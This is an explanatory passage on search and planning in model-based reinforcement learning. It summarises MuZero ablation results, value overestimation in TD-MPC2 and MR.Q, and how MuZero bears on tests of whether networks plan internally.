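In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured which uses of MuZero's search matter. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Sokoban, 9×9 Go, Atari games and simulated robots, and scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for full MuZero.

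| Use of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (training targets look only one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute the policy's training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore remained when the trained agent played from its policy output alone. Searching at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm. Limiting the search to two steps during training still produced reasonably strong policies, even in Go and Sokoban, so a strong policy learned from search need not have come from a deep search.

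Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents a breadth-first search, which tries all actions in order and ignores the policy output. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when the agent computed the next positions with the real game and the value output was the only learned part involved. Errors in the model therefore can't explain the collapse. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a search with five simulations can try each action once and take the one with the highest value. This search did much worse than following the policy output. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value output is wrong more often after actions to which the policy output gives low probability.

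This differs from the result for AlphaZero in chess, where Ruoss and colleagues found that choosing moves by comparing the values of the next positions worked better than using the raw policy output. This may be because a wasted step in Sokoban usually changes the value only slightly, so a small error in the value estimates can reverse the order of two actions. A bad chess move often changes the expected result, so it is easier to detect.

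Search still needs the policy output even when the model is perfect. When agents trained on a few mazes of a simplified Pac-Man played new mazes, searching with the learned model began to lower their scores beyond 125 simulations. When the search used the real game instead, scores still fell once it reached 3,125 simulations.

### When a better planner preserves the errors

A search that avoids a value error can also prevent training from correcting it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, studied this in TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robots. A planner chooses the agent's actions, but the value output learns to predict the returns of a separate policy network. Suppose the value output overrates a position, and the planner searches one step further and finds a better option. The agent never visits the overrated position, so the error remains and can mislead the agent when it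 starts from somewhere else. An agent that simply followed its values would visit that position and learn that its value was wrong.

The value output was 15% too high on a simple hopping task and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with hands. Lin and colleagues reduced this overestimation by training the policy network to stay close to the actions the planner chose.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed the value output instead. They added the same kind of planner to MR.Q, an agent that learns a model but normally acts without searching. MR.Q's model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, yet planning made MR.Q worse on most tasks, and its value estimates became much too high. Chang and colleagues then trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate. If all ten estimates are about 5 for a familiar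 action but range from 2 to 9 for an unfamiliar one, the planner uses 2 for the unfamiliar action and avoids it.

| Benchmark | No planner | Planner added | Planner and lowest of ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Higher scores are better, but Gym uses a different scale. The version in the last column also includes a few smaller changes. Using only two value functions in that version lowered its Gym score by 0.63, so the larger set accounts for much of the gain there. On the Control Suite, acting without a planner still scored slightly higher. The new agent outscored Lin and colleagues' agent on all four benchmarks, so cautious value estimates may protect a planner better than a policy that imitates the planner,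 at least in robot control.

More training may not remove such errors from MuZero either. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero-style losses, as normally used, do not always lead to the correct model and value function, and they proposed a correction.

### MuZero as a check on tests for planning

Like AlphaZero in the small solved games, MuZero can play well partly because it avoids many of the positions where its value output is inaccurate. A contradiction between policy and value therefore does not necessarily mean that a system plans badly, since the value output may be badly wrong about moves the system would never play. Errors about moves to which the policy output gives a substantial probability are more likely to harm its play.

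The policy output can also keep the search from reaching a correct value estimate, which is why Leela's search needed extra time to find the winning move in the forgotten chess puzzles.

MuZero also shows a weakness in the test of raising a network's estimate for a rejected move to see whether the network switches to it. If the policy output gave B only 1% in the example with two moves, a search of 50 simulations would never look at B, so raising B's value to the maximum would change nothing. The test would wrongly suggest that MuZero doesn't choose by value. A network that plans internally might also discard unlikely moves before it evaluates them. Researchers should therefore apply the test to rejected moves that the network rates as plausible, such as the second candidates in Diogo Cruz's chess puzzles.
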